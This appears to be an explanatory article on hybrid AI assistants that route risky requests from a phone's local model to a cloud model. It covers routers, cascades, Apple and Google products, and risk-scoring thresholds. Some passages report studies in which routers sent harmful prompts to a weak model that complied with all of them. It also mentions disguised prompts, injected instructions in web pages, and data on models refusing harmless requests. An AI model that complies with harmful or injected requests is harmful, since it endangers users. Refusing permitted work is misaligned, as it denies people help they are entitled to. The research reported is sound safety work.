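# Hybrid on-device and cloud AI assistants: routing risky requests to larger models

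## The parts of a hybrid assistant and the meanings of risk

A hybrid AI assistant answers some requests with a small language model on the user's phone or laptop (the local model) and sends others to a larger model on a server (the cloud model). Each model and the filters around it form one tier of the system, and escalation means sending a request or a draft answer from the device to the cloud. A local model works offline, costs nothing per question and keeps the user's words on the device, while a cloud model answers more hard questions correctly. Apple runs a model with 3 billion parameters on its devices and reserves its most capable server model for jobs such as complex reasoning. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Designers could also use escalation for safety, by sending the cloud model requests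 that the local model might answer dangerously.

Memory is the main reason a phone runs a small model. To produce each token, which is a word or a piece of one, the processor has to read the model's weights from working memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs over 14 gigabytes, more than most flagship phones can give an app, according to Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*. Quantization compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, commonly 4, which cuts the model to about a quarter of its size but loses some precision. Speed also limits model size. On a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, Ehsani and colleagues found that compressed models with up to about 3 billion weights were quick enough for conversation, while models with 8 and 9 billion took well over 10 seconds to write at most 100 tokens. Heat and battery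 use are further limits. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had an iPhone 16 Pro write 20 long answers in a row with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. The phone warmed up, its speed fell 41.5% below the peak, and the battery lost 5% of its charge.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user types, "I took two paracetamol at noon and a cold remedy at two. Can I take more now?" Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so this person may be nearing an overdose without knowing it.

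The user's words first pass through local filters, checks on the device that can stop a request before any model answers it. A filter may be a list of patterns or a guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Guard models are demanding on a phone because they compete with the local model for the same hardware. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) estimates that running a second model beside the main one takes twice the resources of the main model alone. It proposes instead a short learned prefix that steers the main model towards safe answers and adds less than 10% to computation. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a compressed 2-billion-parameter guard for software agents that operate a phone's apps. It ran on a current phone chip with a median delay of 4.7 seconds, which a user would notice before every answer.

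The next part is the escalation rule, which is either a score with a threshold or a fixed policy. If the rule keeps the paracetamol question on the phone, the local model writes the answer and a local filter may check it. Otherwise the phone sends the question over the network to the cloud model, and server checks, which can be far larger than a phone could hold, run on the question, the finished answer or both. If the network is down, a fail-open design lets the local model answer anyway, while a fail-closed design withholds the answer.

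Some systems add asynchronous review, in which a server checks the local model's answer but finishes after the user has seen it. That may be too late to stop someone from taking a pill, though perhaps soon enough to warn them.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) sorts the checks around a small local model by the decision each one settles: whether to admit the request, which handling policy to apply, whether there is enough source material to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. A system that omits a check still makes that decision by default, for example by admitting every request or releasing every answer. The order of the checks also matters. SAFESHIELD admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, regardless of its detectors for harmful requests, so a dangerous question that fits one of those patterns could get through.

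Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with the checks in place but no longer sharing information. When they withheld the earlier source material from the release check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Their system ran as a single pipeline. In a hybrid assistant, some of the information shared between checks has to cross the network, so a check on the server can use only what the designer chose to send with the request.

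### Routers and cascades

An escalation rule can act before or after the local model writes anything. A router acts before, choosing the tier from the request alone. RouteLLM, a well-known example, was originally built to save money by choosing between a strong and a weak model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) reports that its developers trained it on 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge two models' answers side by side. RouteLLM estimates the probability that the strong model's answer to a new request would win. A hybrid assistant with such a router would send the paracetamol question to the cloud if that probability exceeded a threshold.

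In a cascade, the local model answers first, and the system checks that answer to decide whether to escalate. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee et al., 2026) gives FrugalGPT as an example: a small model writes an answer, a trained classifier scores it, and a low score passes the question to a larger model. With a cascade, the local model might draft a reply that overlooks the cold remedy. If the classifier caught the mistake, the cloud model would answer instead, and the user would have waited for both models.

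So a router is faster than a cascade but has less information when it decides. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) calls routing "a bet on latent complexity" and adds that the choice affects later turns, because the conversation's history accumulates on whichever machine has been answering and becomes harder to move as it grows. For safety, a router can keep a dangerous request from reaching the local model, while a cascade can catch a bad answer to a question that looked innocent. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* that production systems often combine the two. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) had already developed a general version, in which a request goes to any available model and keeps moving until one of the answers is good enough.

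### Three reasons to escalate

Most of this work escalates requests that are too hard for the local model. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) shows how to train a router to do this. For each training prompt, the researchers collected an answer from the device model and one from the cloud model, labelled the prompt by whether the device model sufficed, and trained the router to predict the label.

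A rule can also escalate a request because the local model is unsure, meaning that some measurement taken from the model predicts a wrong answer. Alkiek and colleagues fit a simple statistical model to the network's internal activations at the last token of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Their system has no cloud tier, so when the probability is low, it hands the question to a person. A hybrid assistant could also do this. Uncertainty and difficulty often go together, but a model can be wrong on a hard task even when every measurement of its confidence is high.

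The remaining reason is that the request could cause harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a router should weigh the consequence of a wrong answer as well as its probability. They compare rewriting a meeting note, where a mistake wastes a minute of the user's time, with acting on a customer's account, where it may be irreversible. They would also cap the probability of severe failures, regardless of any savings elsewhere. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but OpenAI has tried something like escalation by harm in ChatGPT. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model by conversation type, complexity, need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations with signs of acute distress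 would soon go to a reasoning model too. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company had begun testing such a system, which routed each message separately. Both models run in the cloud, so this is a precedent for escalating by harm but not for dividing requests between a device and the cloud.

The reasons can disagree about the same request. The judgements in this table are illustrative, and a particular local model might behave differently.

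| Request | Too hard for the local model? | Is the local model unsure? | Could a bad answer cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize this 60-page contract." | Yes, the text is long and its clauses depend on each other | Perhaps not; a fluent summary can omit a clause without any sign of doubt | Some, though the user can check the contract |
| "Who was mayor of this village in 1911?" | No reasoning needed, only a fact the model may lack | Yes | Hardly any |
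| "I took two paracetamol and a cold remedy. Can I take more?" | It looks easy | Perhaps not; dosing advice is common in training text | Yes, possibly liver damage |

A rule based on difficulty alone would send the contract to the cloud and keep the overdose question on the phone. Kassem and colleagues measured a similar mismatch between routing and risk in three RouteLLM-style routers. The routers sent between 92% and 100% of simple programming and arithmetic problems to the strong model, although the problems were chosen so that the weak model could do them just as well. The same routers sent the strong model only 4%, 8% and 48% of 50 plainly harmful prompts. Most of the harmful prompts therefore went to Mistral-7B, which complied with every one of them under all the conditions tested. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused them all when they came without the more persuasive kind of disguise.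 Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers responded to a request's category and hardly at all to its difficulty. The models are old now, but training a router on which answers people prefer still doesn't require it to send dangerous requests to the stronger model.

"Could cause harm" covers two kinds of request. The prompts in that experiment were harmful requests, where the danger is that a model complies. The paracetamol question is a high-stakes request, where the user wants honest help and the danger is that the help is wrong. But the same words could come from someone planning to hurt themselves, in which case both dangers are present. Refusing well and knowing pharmacology are different abilities, and a cloud model that is much better at one may be only a little better at the other. Researchers also test them separately. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), for example, is a benchmark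 of questions about over-the-counter medicines.

### What counts as an error

A harmful answer gives real help to someone trying to do damage, or would injure a person who acted on it. A wrongful refusal withholds an answer to a harmless request. Both are faults in what the user receives, and reducing one tends to increase the other. An assistant that refused everything, for example, would never give a harmful answer. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that the least harmful of 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

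The escalation rule can itself err in two ways. A missed escalation is a harmful or high-stakes request that the rule leaves with the local model, and a needless escalation is a harmless request that it sends to the cloud. Nurses who sort callers by telephone call similar errors under-triage, when an urgent case stays at home, and over-triage, when a routine one goes to hospital. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report that language models asked directly to do this job over-triaged up to half the cases in one subset of their data. Making a model work through the nurses' guidelines cut over-triage to at most 2%, while under-triage stayed low.

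A missed escalation does not always lead to a harmful answer, because the local model may get the paracetamol question right. The larger model may also give a poor answer after a successful escalation. "Needless" also refers only to safety, so escalating a harmless 60-page contract counts as needless even if the user gets a much better summary.

The main test of a hybrid assistant is whether it gives fewer harmful answers than the local model alone, and how close it comes to the cloud model alone. In an invented example, if a thousand requests drew 40 harmful answers from the local model, 10 from the cloud model and 16 from the hybrid, the hybrid would close four fifths of the gap. There is some reason to expect a gap. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found that safety rose steadily with model size, while compression to 4 bits reduced it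 very little. But even a hybrid that matched the cloud model would still give some harmful answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team judged 888 answers from four well-known chatbots, since superseded, and rated between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

Beating the weaker model is also an easy test for a router. Bhatti and Vaddina trained routers to choose between pairs of models, then tested them on kinds of harmful request absent from training. On average, the routed pair gave harmful output on 22.3% of requests, compared with 23.0% for the single model that had looked safer in training. In 91% of cases, the router sent every test request to that model. They advise comparing a router with the best single model one could have picked beforehand. For a hybrid assistant, that would usually be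 the cloud model, which can't be used when the phone has no signal or the user's words must stay on the device.

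## How shipped products divide requests between device and cloud

The routers in those experiments were research code, but Apple has built a router into its phones, tablets and computers as part of Siri AI, the new version of its assistant announced in June 2026. According to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026), an English beta began rolling out in September, and five more languages followed in October. Apple has published a lot about the assistant's models but much less about the rule that chooses between them.

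### Apple's five models

Apple built five models for the 2026 system in collaboration with Google, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core (AFM is short for Apple Foundation Model) is the 3-billion-parameter model from the previous section, and it uses all its parameters for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it needs one of Apple's more capable chips.

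The other three run on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's server system for AI requests, which is designed so that user data is neither kept nor visible to Apple. AFM 3 Cloud is the general-purpose server model, ADM 3 Cloud generates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the most demanding requests, including tasks where the model operates other software. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres, while the other two run on Apple's own chips. Apple doesn't give parameter counts for the server models, so outsiders can't tell how much larger they are than the on-device models.

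A model with 20 billion parameters would not normally fit in a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps the full set of weights in flash storage. When a prompt arrives, a small part of the network that is always loaded selects the groups of weights, called experts, that suit the prompt. The device copies those experts into working memory and combines them with a shared set to form a much smaller model, which generates the answer. Most models with experts choose new ones for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so the device repeats the selection only from time to time as the answer grows.

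Apple calls this selection "routing" too, although it happens inside one model and sends nothing to a server. Apple also fixes the number of working parameters in advance for each use, with dictation and Siri's new voices, for example, running on 1 billion. So "the local model" can mean different things on different Apple devices, and even in different features of one device. A missed escalation may therefore have worse results on an older phone than on a new one.

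Apple's published test results don't show how much a user gains from escalation, because they include no comparison of a device model with a cloud model. Graders compared each new model with the one it replaced. They preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. For AFM 3 Cloud, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. The only new text models compared with each other were two server models, and overall satisfaction was roughly 10% higher with Cloud Pro than with Cloud. The graders looked at whether answers followed instructions, were true and were well presented. Apple describes its safety methods, including guard models for particular languages and attempts by native speakers to provoke bad answers, but gives no safety figures.

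In June Apple promised a technical report "later this summer" that might have filled some of these gaps, but it does not seem to have appeared. An August copy of *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) noted that Apple had yet to publish benchmark results for the new models. In late October, Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had published no model card (the usual summary of what a model is and how it performs) for Core Advanced. Apple's latest technical report still seems to be *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which covers the previous generation.

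### The System Orchestrator

Apple's System Orchestrator picks the tier for each request. Craig Federighi, the company's software chief, explained the process to reporters in June, and 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* reproduces his remarks. On-device models first turn speech into text and interpret what is on the screen. The orchestrator then gathers what the request needs, such as an action in one of the user's apps or an item from an index of the user's content. An on-device model can complete some requests at that point. If the orchestrator determines that the user has asked "a more sophisticated question", it contacts a model on PCC.

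Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told the same audience that the goal was to match each request to the model that gives "the best response at the lowest latency". Response quality and latency, the delay before the answer arrives, often conflict. Subramanya did not say how Apple balances them, or whether the "best" response means a safe one as well as a correct one.

Apple gives similar reasons in writing. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes PCC as a system for work "more complex than on-device models can handle". In *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 14 September 2026, Apple writes that a task may go to PCC when it needs more computing power than the device has. These are the only triggers Apple has documented. Neither document describes escalation by risk, nor do Apple's research page on the five models, its developer video about PCC or the June talk. The orchestrator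 could still have a risk rule that Apple keeps quiet, since publishing it would help people get around it.

Escalating requests by complexity will send some high-stakes ones to a larger model by accident. Apple lists operating other software among the jobs for Cloud Pro, so an instruction to find an invoice, pay it and email the receipt would probably go to the strongest model because it has several steps. A mistake in that task could also cost the user money. The overdose question from the previous section is short and has no steps, so it may not be escalated. Siri might look up some facts for it, because Federighi said that answers about general knowledge draw on a separate Apple information service, but Apple has not said which model would then write the answer.

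### Watching the router from outside

Outside researchers have observed some of what Apple leaves out. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the user's device. They worked on a Mac mini running macOS 15.5, after switching off the protection that normally blocks inspection of Apple's system programs. Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, divides its work among several background programs, or daemons. The researchers asked the Notes app to summarize a text and recorded the messages the daemons exchanged. They later confirmed on a research iPhone running iOS 26.2 that the phone worked the same way.

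Dittmar and colleagues found that a daemon called modelmanagerd chose whether a request ran on the device or in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It chose PCC only if the local models could not handle that type of request. Another daemon then checked the server's identity and sent the request. The researchers also tried 14 features on macOS 15.4 and found that half used PCC.

| Where the feature appears | Stayed on the Mac | Went to PCC |
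|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools, available in many apps | Proofread; rewrite; make friendly, professional or concise | Summarize; create key points; make a list; make a table; follow a custom instruction |
| Mail | Automatic preview summary | Summarize; smart reply |
| Images | Image generation; emoji generation; photo cleanup | None |

The results suggest a fixed policy in which the feature determines whether a request runs on the device or the server. Under such a policy, if someone had typed the paracetamol question into a note, "Proofread" would have kept the text on the Mac and "Summarize" would have sent it to the server. Dittmar and colleagues do not report trying different texts within one feature, so they could have missed a further check on content, but their account of the daemons mentions only the type of request.

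A fixed policy like this helps safety because it is predictable and an attacker can't change its decision by rewording the request. But it keeps even dangerous text on the device if the feature is classed as simple. If a user had asked for a friendlier version of a threatening letter, the local model would have rewritten it every time.

Dittmar and colleagues also found that the system chose the tier without telling the user, and that no setting restricted Apple Intelligence to local models. In their results, the summaries that Mail displays automatically stayed on the Mac, so their warning that anyone who turns on Apple Intelligence will have all their emails summarized on PCC seems too broad.

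Users could check afterwards which requests had gone to the cloud. Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025) quotes Apple's instructions for exporting a list of the requests that a phone had sent to PCC over the last 15 minutes or 7 days. The export was a file for a text reader, so probably few people looked at it. Apple still offers such a log in its 2026 software. The log was made for people who worry about privacy, and it records what left the device. A missed escalation stays on the device, so it leaves no entry. Someone who got a bad medical answer could learn that the question never reached the larger model only by noticing that it was missing from the log.

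All this predates the 2026 redesign. Image generation stayed on the Mac in the study, but Apple now says that its Image Playground app sends the user's description to PCC. Other features may also have moved between device and cloud. Simon found that the modelmanagerd daemon still manages model sessions on macOS 27.

Simon studied Apple's models on a MacBook Pro by watching its system log, its record of file reads, and its power and memory meters. He did not open the model files, because the licence forbids reverse engineering. Besides the main model, he found a separate safety process that held two models of 300 million parameters each. Judging by their names, one classifies text and the other guards against unsafe images. The log also showed a filter for cleaning up text and a list of tokens that the main model may not write. In Simon's reconstruction, the safety models screen the request,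 the main model writes an answer, and a further check follows. Shortly after a long request, the safety process took up 0.7 of the 2.0 gibibytes of memory that the models were using, or about a third, although its two models are tiny beside the main one.

These are one person's measurements on one computer, and they show which parts are present but not how well the guards work. They suggest that Apple already has something close to a risk score on the device. Neither Simon nor Apple describes a flagged request going to the cloud for a better answer, so the safety models probably just block what they flag. If the classifier is good enough, Apple could pass the classifier's result to the orchestrator and try escalating requests by risk without adding another model to the phone.

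### Apps that choose the tier themselves

Third-party developers use Apple's models through the Foundation Models framework, a set of ready-made commands, and have to choose between the on-device and server models themselves. Siri's router does not make that choice for their apps. In the developer video *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2026), three lines of code send a prompt to the on-device model. To use the server instead, the developer changes the line that opens the session to `LanguageModelSession(model: PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel())`, and the rest of the app can stay the same.

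Apple advises developers to choose between its on-device model and PCC on practical grounds. The on-device model works offline and has no limit on requests, whereas PCC needs a connection and gives each user a daily allowance. The server model can take in 32,768 tokens at once, against 4,096 on the device, or 8,192 on newer devices with this year's software. It can also write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, and the developer can set this reasoning to light, moderate or deep. Apple tells developers to test both models on their own feature before deciding, and adds that the on-device model may do better than they expect. Apple does not mention the harm that a wrong answer could do.

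A separate developer guide, which Simon cites, does advise against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. This advice would help with the paracetamol question, because working out whether someone may take another dose involves adding up the doses so far. A developer who followed the guide would send the question to the server because the on-device model is weak at maths, even if they hadn't considered overdoses.

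Leaving the choice to the app could work well for safety, because a developer knows what an app is for. The maker of a medicine reminder could send every question typed into the app's dosing section to the server. This requires no classifier and misses nothing typed there as long as the connection holds. In a general note-taking app, users may write anything, so the developer could have the on-device model label each request and send the risky ones to the server. Users would then wait longer, and the small model might miss some risky requests. Many developers will have good reasons to do neither, since a feature that runs only on the device works on a plane and has no request limit. Apple also offers the server model only to apps with fewer than 2 million downloads, so the makers of the most popular apps, whose mistakes would reach the most people, would have to find a cloud model elsewhere.

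### Android and Google's Pixel phones

Google's system for Android also leaves the choice to the developer. Its local model, Gemini Nano, runs inside a system service called AICore, which had no direct internet access when it was introduced (Android Developers Blog, 2024). A local model without that access can't send requests to the cloud itself, so the app has to send them.

Google has since begun to offer developers a tool for this, which Android Developers Blog (2026) described in April as experimental. The developer chooses one of several modes. In "prefer on device" mode, the app uses Gemini Nano, or the cloud if the phone doesn't have Gemini Nano. In "prefer in cloud" mode, it uses the server, or the phone's model when there is no connection. In these two modes the choice depends on what is available, not on how difficult or dangerous the request is.

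With "prefer on device", the paracetamol question would stay on a phone that has Gemini Nano, while a phone without it would send the same question to a server. The owner of the less capable phone might then get the safer answer. How much safer would depend on the developer, who also chooses the cloud model. The sample code from April uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model, and the code in Google's *Hybrid inference* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, the developer can also request a fuller or a faster version of Gemini Nano. The gap between the on-device and cloud models could therefore be quite different in two apps that use the same mode.

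The local models in this tool are also meant for single exchanges. If the user follows the paracetamol question with "I've had some wine, does that matter?", the local model will receive no mention of a drug unless the developer includes the earlier message in the new prompt. Google's guide has a section on custom routing for apps whose needs the standard modes don't cover, and a developer could presumably use custom routing to add a risk rule.

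Google itself chooses between device and cloud in its own Pixel features. Yagnik (2025) announced Private AI Compute, a protected server system that resembles Apple's PCC and runs Gemini models, because some tasks need more reasoning and computing power than a phone can supply. The first features to use it were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app, which gained summaries in more languages. 9to5Google noted that Magic Cue also continued to use Gemini Nano on the phone. Yagnik did not explain how Magic Cue divides work between the phone and the cloud, and he mentioned no trigger based on risk.

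Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the servers, which had until then erased everything at the end of each task, would gain a lasting memory. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), this memory will be encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. It could make switching between device and cloud easier in the middle of a conversation. A cloud model with access to it might have the information about the paracetamol when the user asked about wine. Google says the design allows such continuity but has not yet linked it to a product.

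### Scam detection in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser does have a trigger based on danger, although what it checks is a web page and not a request to an assistant. The feature looks for technical support scams, in which a page pretends that the visitor's computer has a virus and urges them to pay for a repair or hand over control of the machine. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how it works:

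1. Chrome notices something on the page that is typical of these scams, such as code that takes over the keyboard.
2. It gives the contents of the page to Gemini Nano on the user's computer and asks for particular facts, such as what the page is trying to do.
3. It sends those facts to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site and reaches a verdict.
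5. If the verdict is that the page is probably a scam, Chrome covers it with a warning.

The local model is included because it can check the page at the moment the user sees it. Bawa and colleagues found that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so it is often gone before Google's crawlers arrive. Some sites also show the crawlers a harmless version. The server has information about the site that a single browser lacks, so each tier contributes something the other can't get. In most hybrid assistants, by contrast, the cloud model could do the local model's job if cost, privacy and the connection allowed.

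The design also keeps most of the page off the network, since Safe Browsing receives the local model's findings, not the page's text. This limits what the server can correct. If Gemini Nano misclassifies a scam as a genuine support page, the server receives a misleading description and has only its other information to check it against. The system can also miss a scam earlier, if the page contains none of the signs that trigger the local model. Google keeps those signs narrow because running a language model on every page would slow the computer down.

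Timing is another weakness. Chrome runs the check in the background to avoid interrupting browsing, so a visitor may be reading the page, or already dialling the number on it, before a warning appears. Bawa and colleagues say that Google is studying how scammers might exploit this timing, as well as attacks that place instructions to the model in the page's text.

Chrome sends these findings to Google only for people who have switched on Enhanced Protection. Everyone else is protected once Google adds the sites it has discovered to a shared blocklist, which may often be too late for sites that last 10 minutes. Google was still describing the feature on its safety site in July 2026 and planned to extend it to other scams. Google says there that Enhanced Protection keeps people twice as safe as the standard setting, but that figure covers all of the setting's protections combined. Bawa and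 colleagues call language models "relatively effective" at classifying websites but give no detection rate or number of false alarms, so we don't know how much the two-tier check contributes.

An assistant could use the same arrangement. A lightweight trigger on the phone would detect a drug name or a mention of self-harm, the local model would extract the relevant facts, and a server would decide whether to answer, warn or refuse. Chrome's task is easier, though, because it can show the page first and cover it later, and users wouldn't notice a needless check. An assistant that checked before answering would make the user wait for every false alarm.

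### The products compared

The table covers only Apple and Google. It omits Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs and Samsung's Galaxy phones, whose makers may have documented other rules. The last column describes the safety role of escalating a request to the cloud and excludes filters that run on the device or in the cloud.

| Product | What triggers escalation | Who decides | Is the user told? | Documented safety role of escalation |
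|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI and Apple Intelligence, 2026 | A request too complex for the device, or one that needs more computing power | Apple's System Orchestrator | Through an optional log of requests sent to PCC | None |
| Apple Intelligence on macOS 15.4 | The feature in use, such as Summarize | Apple's modelmanagerd | Not at the time; an exportable report listed requests sent to PCC | None |
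| Apps built on Apple's Foundation Models framework | The app's code selects the PCC model | The developer | Up to the app; Apple's log covers requests to PCC | None |
| Android apps with Google's hybrid tool | Gemini Nano is missing, or the developer has preferred the cloud or written a custom rule | The developer | Up to the app | None |
| Magic Cue and Recorder on Pixel phones | A task beyond the phone's abilities | Google, by a rule that its announcement does not give | Not covered in the announcement | None |
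| Scam detection in Chrome | Signs of a technical support scam on a web page | Chrome starts the check and Safe Browsing gives the verdict | The user opts in to Enhanced Protection and sees a warning if the page looks like a scam | Identifying scam pages |

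## How a device decides which requests to escalate

Chrome's scam detector decides what to escalate based on danger, but Apple and Google document no such rule for their assistants. An assistant that worked this way would need to estimate the risk of answering a request on the phone. Most escalation rules compute a score s(x) for a request x and send x to the cloud if s(x) is at least a threshold τ. The designer has to decide what the score measures and where to set the threshold.

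The request x should include the conversation so far, because the follow-up question about wine is risky only after the one about paracetamol.

### Six signals

A designer can use any of the signals in this table alone or combine several into one score.

| Signal | Input | Output | Cost on a phone | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed topic rule | Words in the request, or the app or action it involves | Yes or no | Almost nothing | Misses a danger that the user describes in unexpected words |
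| Guard model on the prompt | The request | Probability that it is unsafe | A second model in memory, and a delay of about a tenth of a second to several seconds | Passes a well-meant question whose answer could hurt someone |
| Token probabilities | The local model's probabilities as it writes | Average uncertainty | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself | Low uncertainty about a bad answer |
| Probe on hidden states | Numbers inside the local model as it reads | Probability that the request is high-stakes | Almost nothing once the model is running | Misses many cases if it may raise few false alarms |
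| Agreement between samples | Several answers to one request | Share of answers that agree | One more answer per sample | The same mistake in every answer |
| Check of the draft | The request and the local model's answer | Probability that the answer is harmful | Writing the answer, then running a guard | Passes an answer that leaves out a vital fact |

Fixed rules work best when the designer can name the danger in advance. A list of drug names would catch the paracetamol question, but it would miss "Can I have more of those white tablets?" and needlessly escalate "How do you spell paracetamol?" Actions are easier to sort than questions, because an assistant has to express an action as a precise command. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) puts commands into four risk tiers. Examples, from the lowest tier to the highest, are searching a calendar, saving an unsent email, sending an email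 to an outsider, and permanently deleting a file. A command's tier depends on its details as well as its name, so reading one file and exporting all of them can fall into different tiers.

A guard model copes better with rewording. The prompt filter in *LiteLMGuard* (2025) took about 135 milliseconds on the phones its developers tested, a delay few users would notice. The guard in *MobileGrail*, which examines screenshots and writes out its reasoning, was much slower and occupied 3.67 gibibytes of memory. But developers usually train guards to recognize harmful requests, not high-stakes ones. The paracetamol question breaks no safety policy, so a guard could correctly label it safe, and the rule would then leave it on the phone.

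Token probabilities come from the local model itself. At each step, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v that it might write next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is near zero if one token has almost all the probability, and it grows as more tokens become plausible. Its average over the whole answer serves as an uncertainty score. The phone has already computed the probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. But the local model has to write an answer first, so the score suits a cascade and not a router. It can also be a weak predictor of failure. Younesi tried to predict which of a small model's actions would fail and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Token uncertainty alone reached 0.565, where guessing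 gives 0.5. Combining it with other signals raised this to 0.829.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Alkiek and colleagues' correctness estimate comes from a probe that detects errors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, which could lead to significant harm, as medical or investment advice might. These probes did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They needed roughly a millionth of the computation because they reused hidden states that the main model had already computed.

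The probes caught fewer high-stakes conversations under a strict limit on false alarms. When McKenzie and colleagues let them flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. An escalation rule can accept more false alarms than a filter that blocks requests, because the user gets a slower answer instead of a refusal. The probes caught many more high-stakes cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations, but sending that many harmless requests to the cloud would defeat much of the purpose of a local model. The main experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters, so someone would have to repeat them on a model small enough for a phone.

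Sampling several answers to the same question can reveal that a model's answer is unstable. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters changed its answer to 77% of the questions under at least one of eight orders. A user would want such a model to escalate those questions. Each extra answer takes time and drains the battery, so Younesi's system asks for more samples only if the signals that need less computation are inconclusive. Agreement among the answers is also poor evidence that they are safe, because a model that doesn't connect the cold remedy with paracetamol could give the same dangerous advice five times.

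A guard that checks the draft reply examines what the user would actually receive, but it can miss an omission. For example, "Yes, you can take two more" looks harmless unless the guard also has the ingredient list for the user's cold remedy.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that s(x) is the probability that x is risky, meaning harmful or high-stakes. Let M be the cost of a missed escalation and N the cost of a needless one, each compared with making the right choice. Keeping the request on the phone has an expected cost of s(x) × M, because this is a mistake only if the request is risky. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − s(x)) × N. Escalation is therefore the better choice when

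s(x) × M ≥ (1 − s(x)) × N

which rearranges to

s(x) ≥ N / (M + N) = τ

In an invented example, the delay and loss of privacy from any escalation count as 1 unit of harm, and a harmful answer counts as 1,000. On risky requests, the local model gives a harmful answer 8% of the time and the cloud model 3%. Escalating a risky request prevents 5% of 1,000, or 50 units of expected harm, and adds 1 unit. So M is 49, N is 1, and τ is 1/50, or 0.02.

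A device should send a request with a 5% chance of being risky to the cloud, because the expected loss is 2.45 if it keeps the request and 0.95 if it sends it. It should keep a request with a 1% chance, since the expected loss is then 0.49 for keeping it and 0.99 for sending it. The threshold for escalation is far below the 50% at which a classifier would normally call something unsafe, so the device can be right to escalate a request that is almost certainly harmless.

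The threshold τ also depends on how bad the harm would be. If the loss from a harmful answer were 10,000, τ would fall to 0.002. If the cloud model were no safer than the local one, escalation would not reduce expected harm, and no request would be worth sending to the cloud.

Published systems tend to set their thresholds in other ways. Younesi chose thresholds that would send about 30% of actions to the larger model. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) escalates a request if a safety classifier scores its risk above 0.7. If that score were a true probability, the formula would imply that a needless escalation is more than twice as bad as a missed one. Few designers would defend that, so 0.7 was probably a conventional setting.

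### When the score is not a true probability

The formula works only if the score is calibrated. This means that about 2% of the requests that score 0.02 are really risky, about 30% of those that score 0.3, and so on. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a classifier's n predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that were correct:

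ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. A guard that was 95% confident every time and right 80% of the time would have an ECE of 15%.

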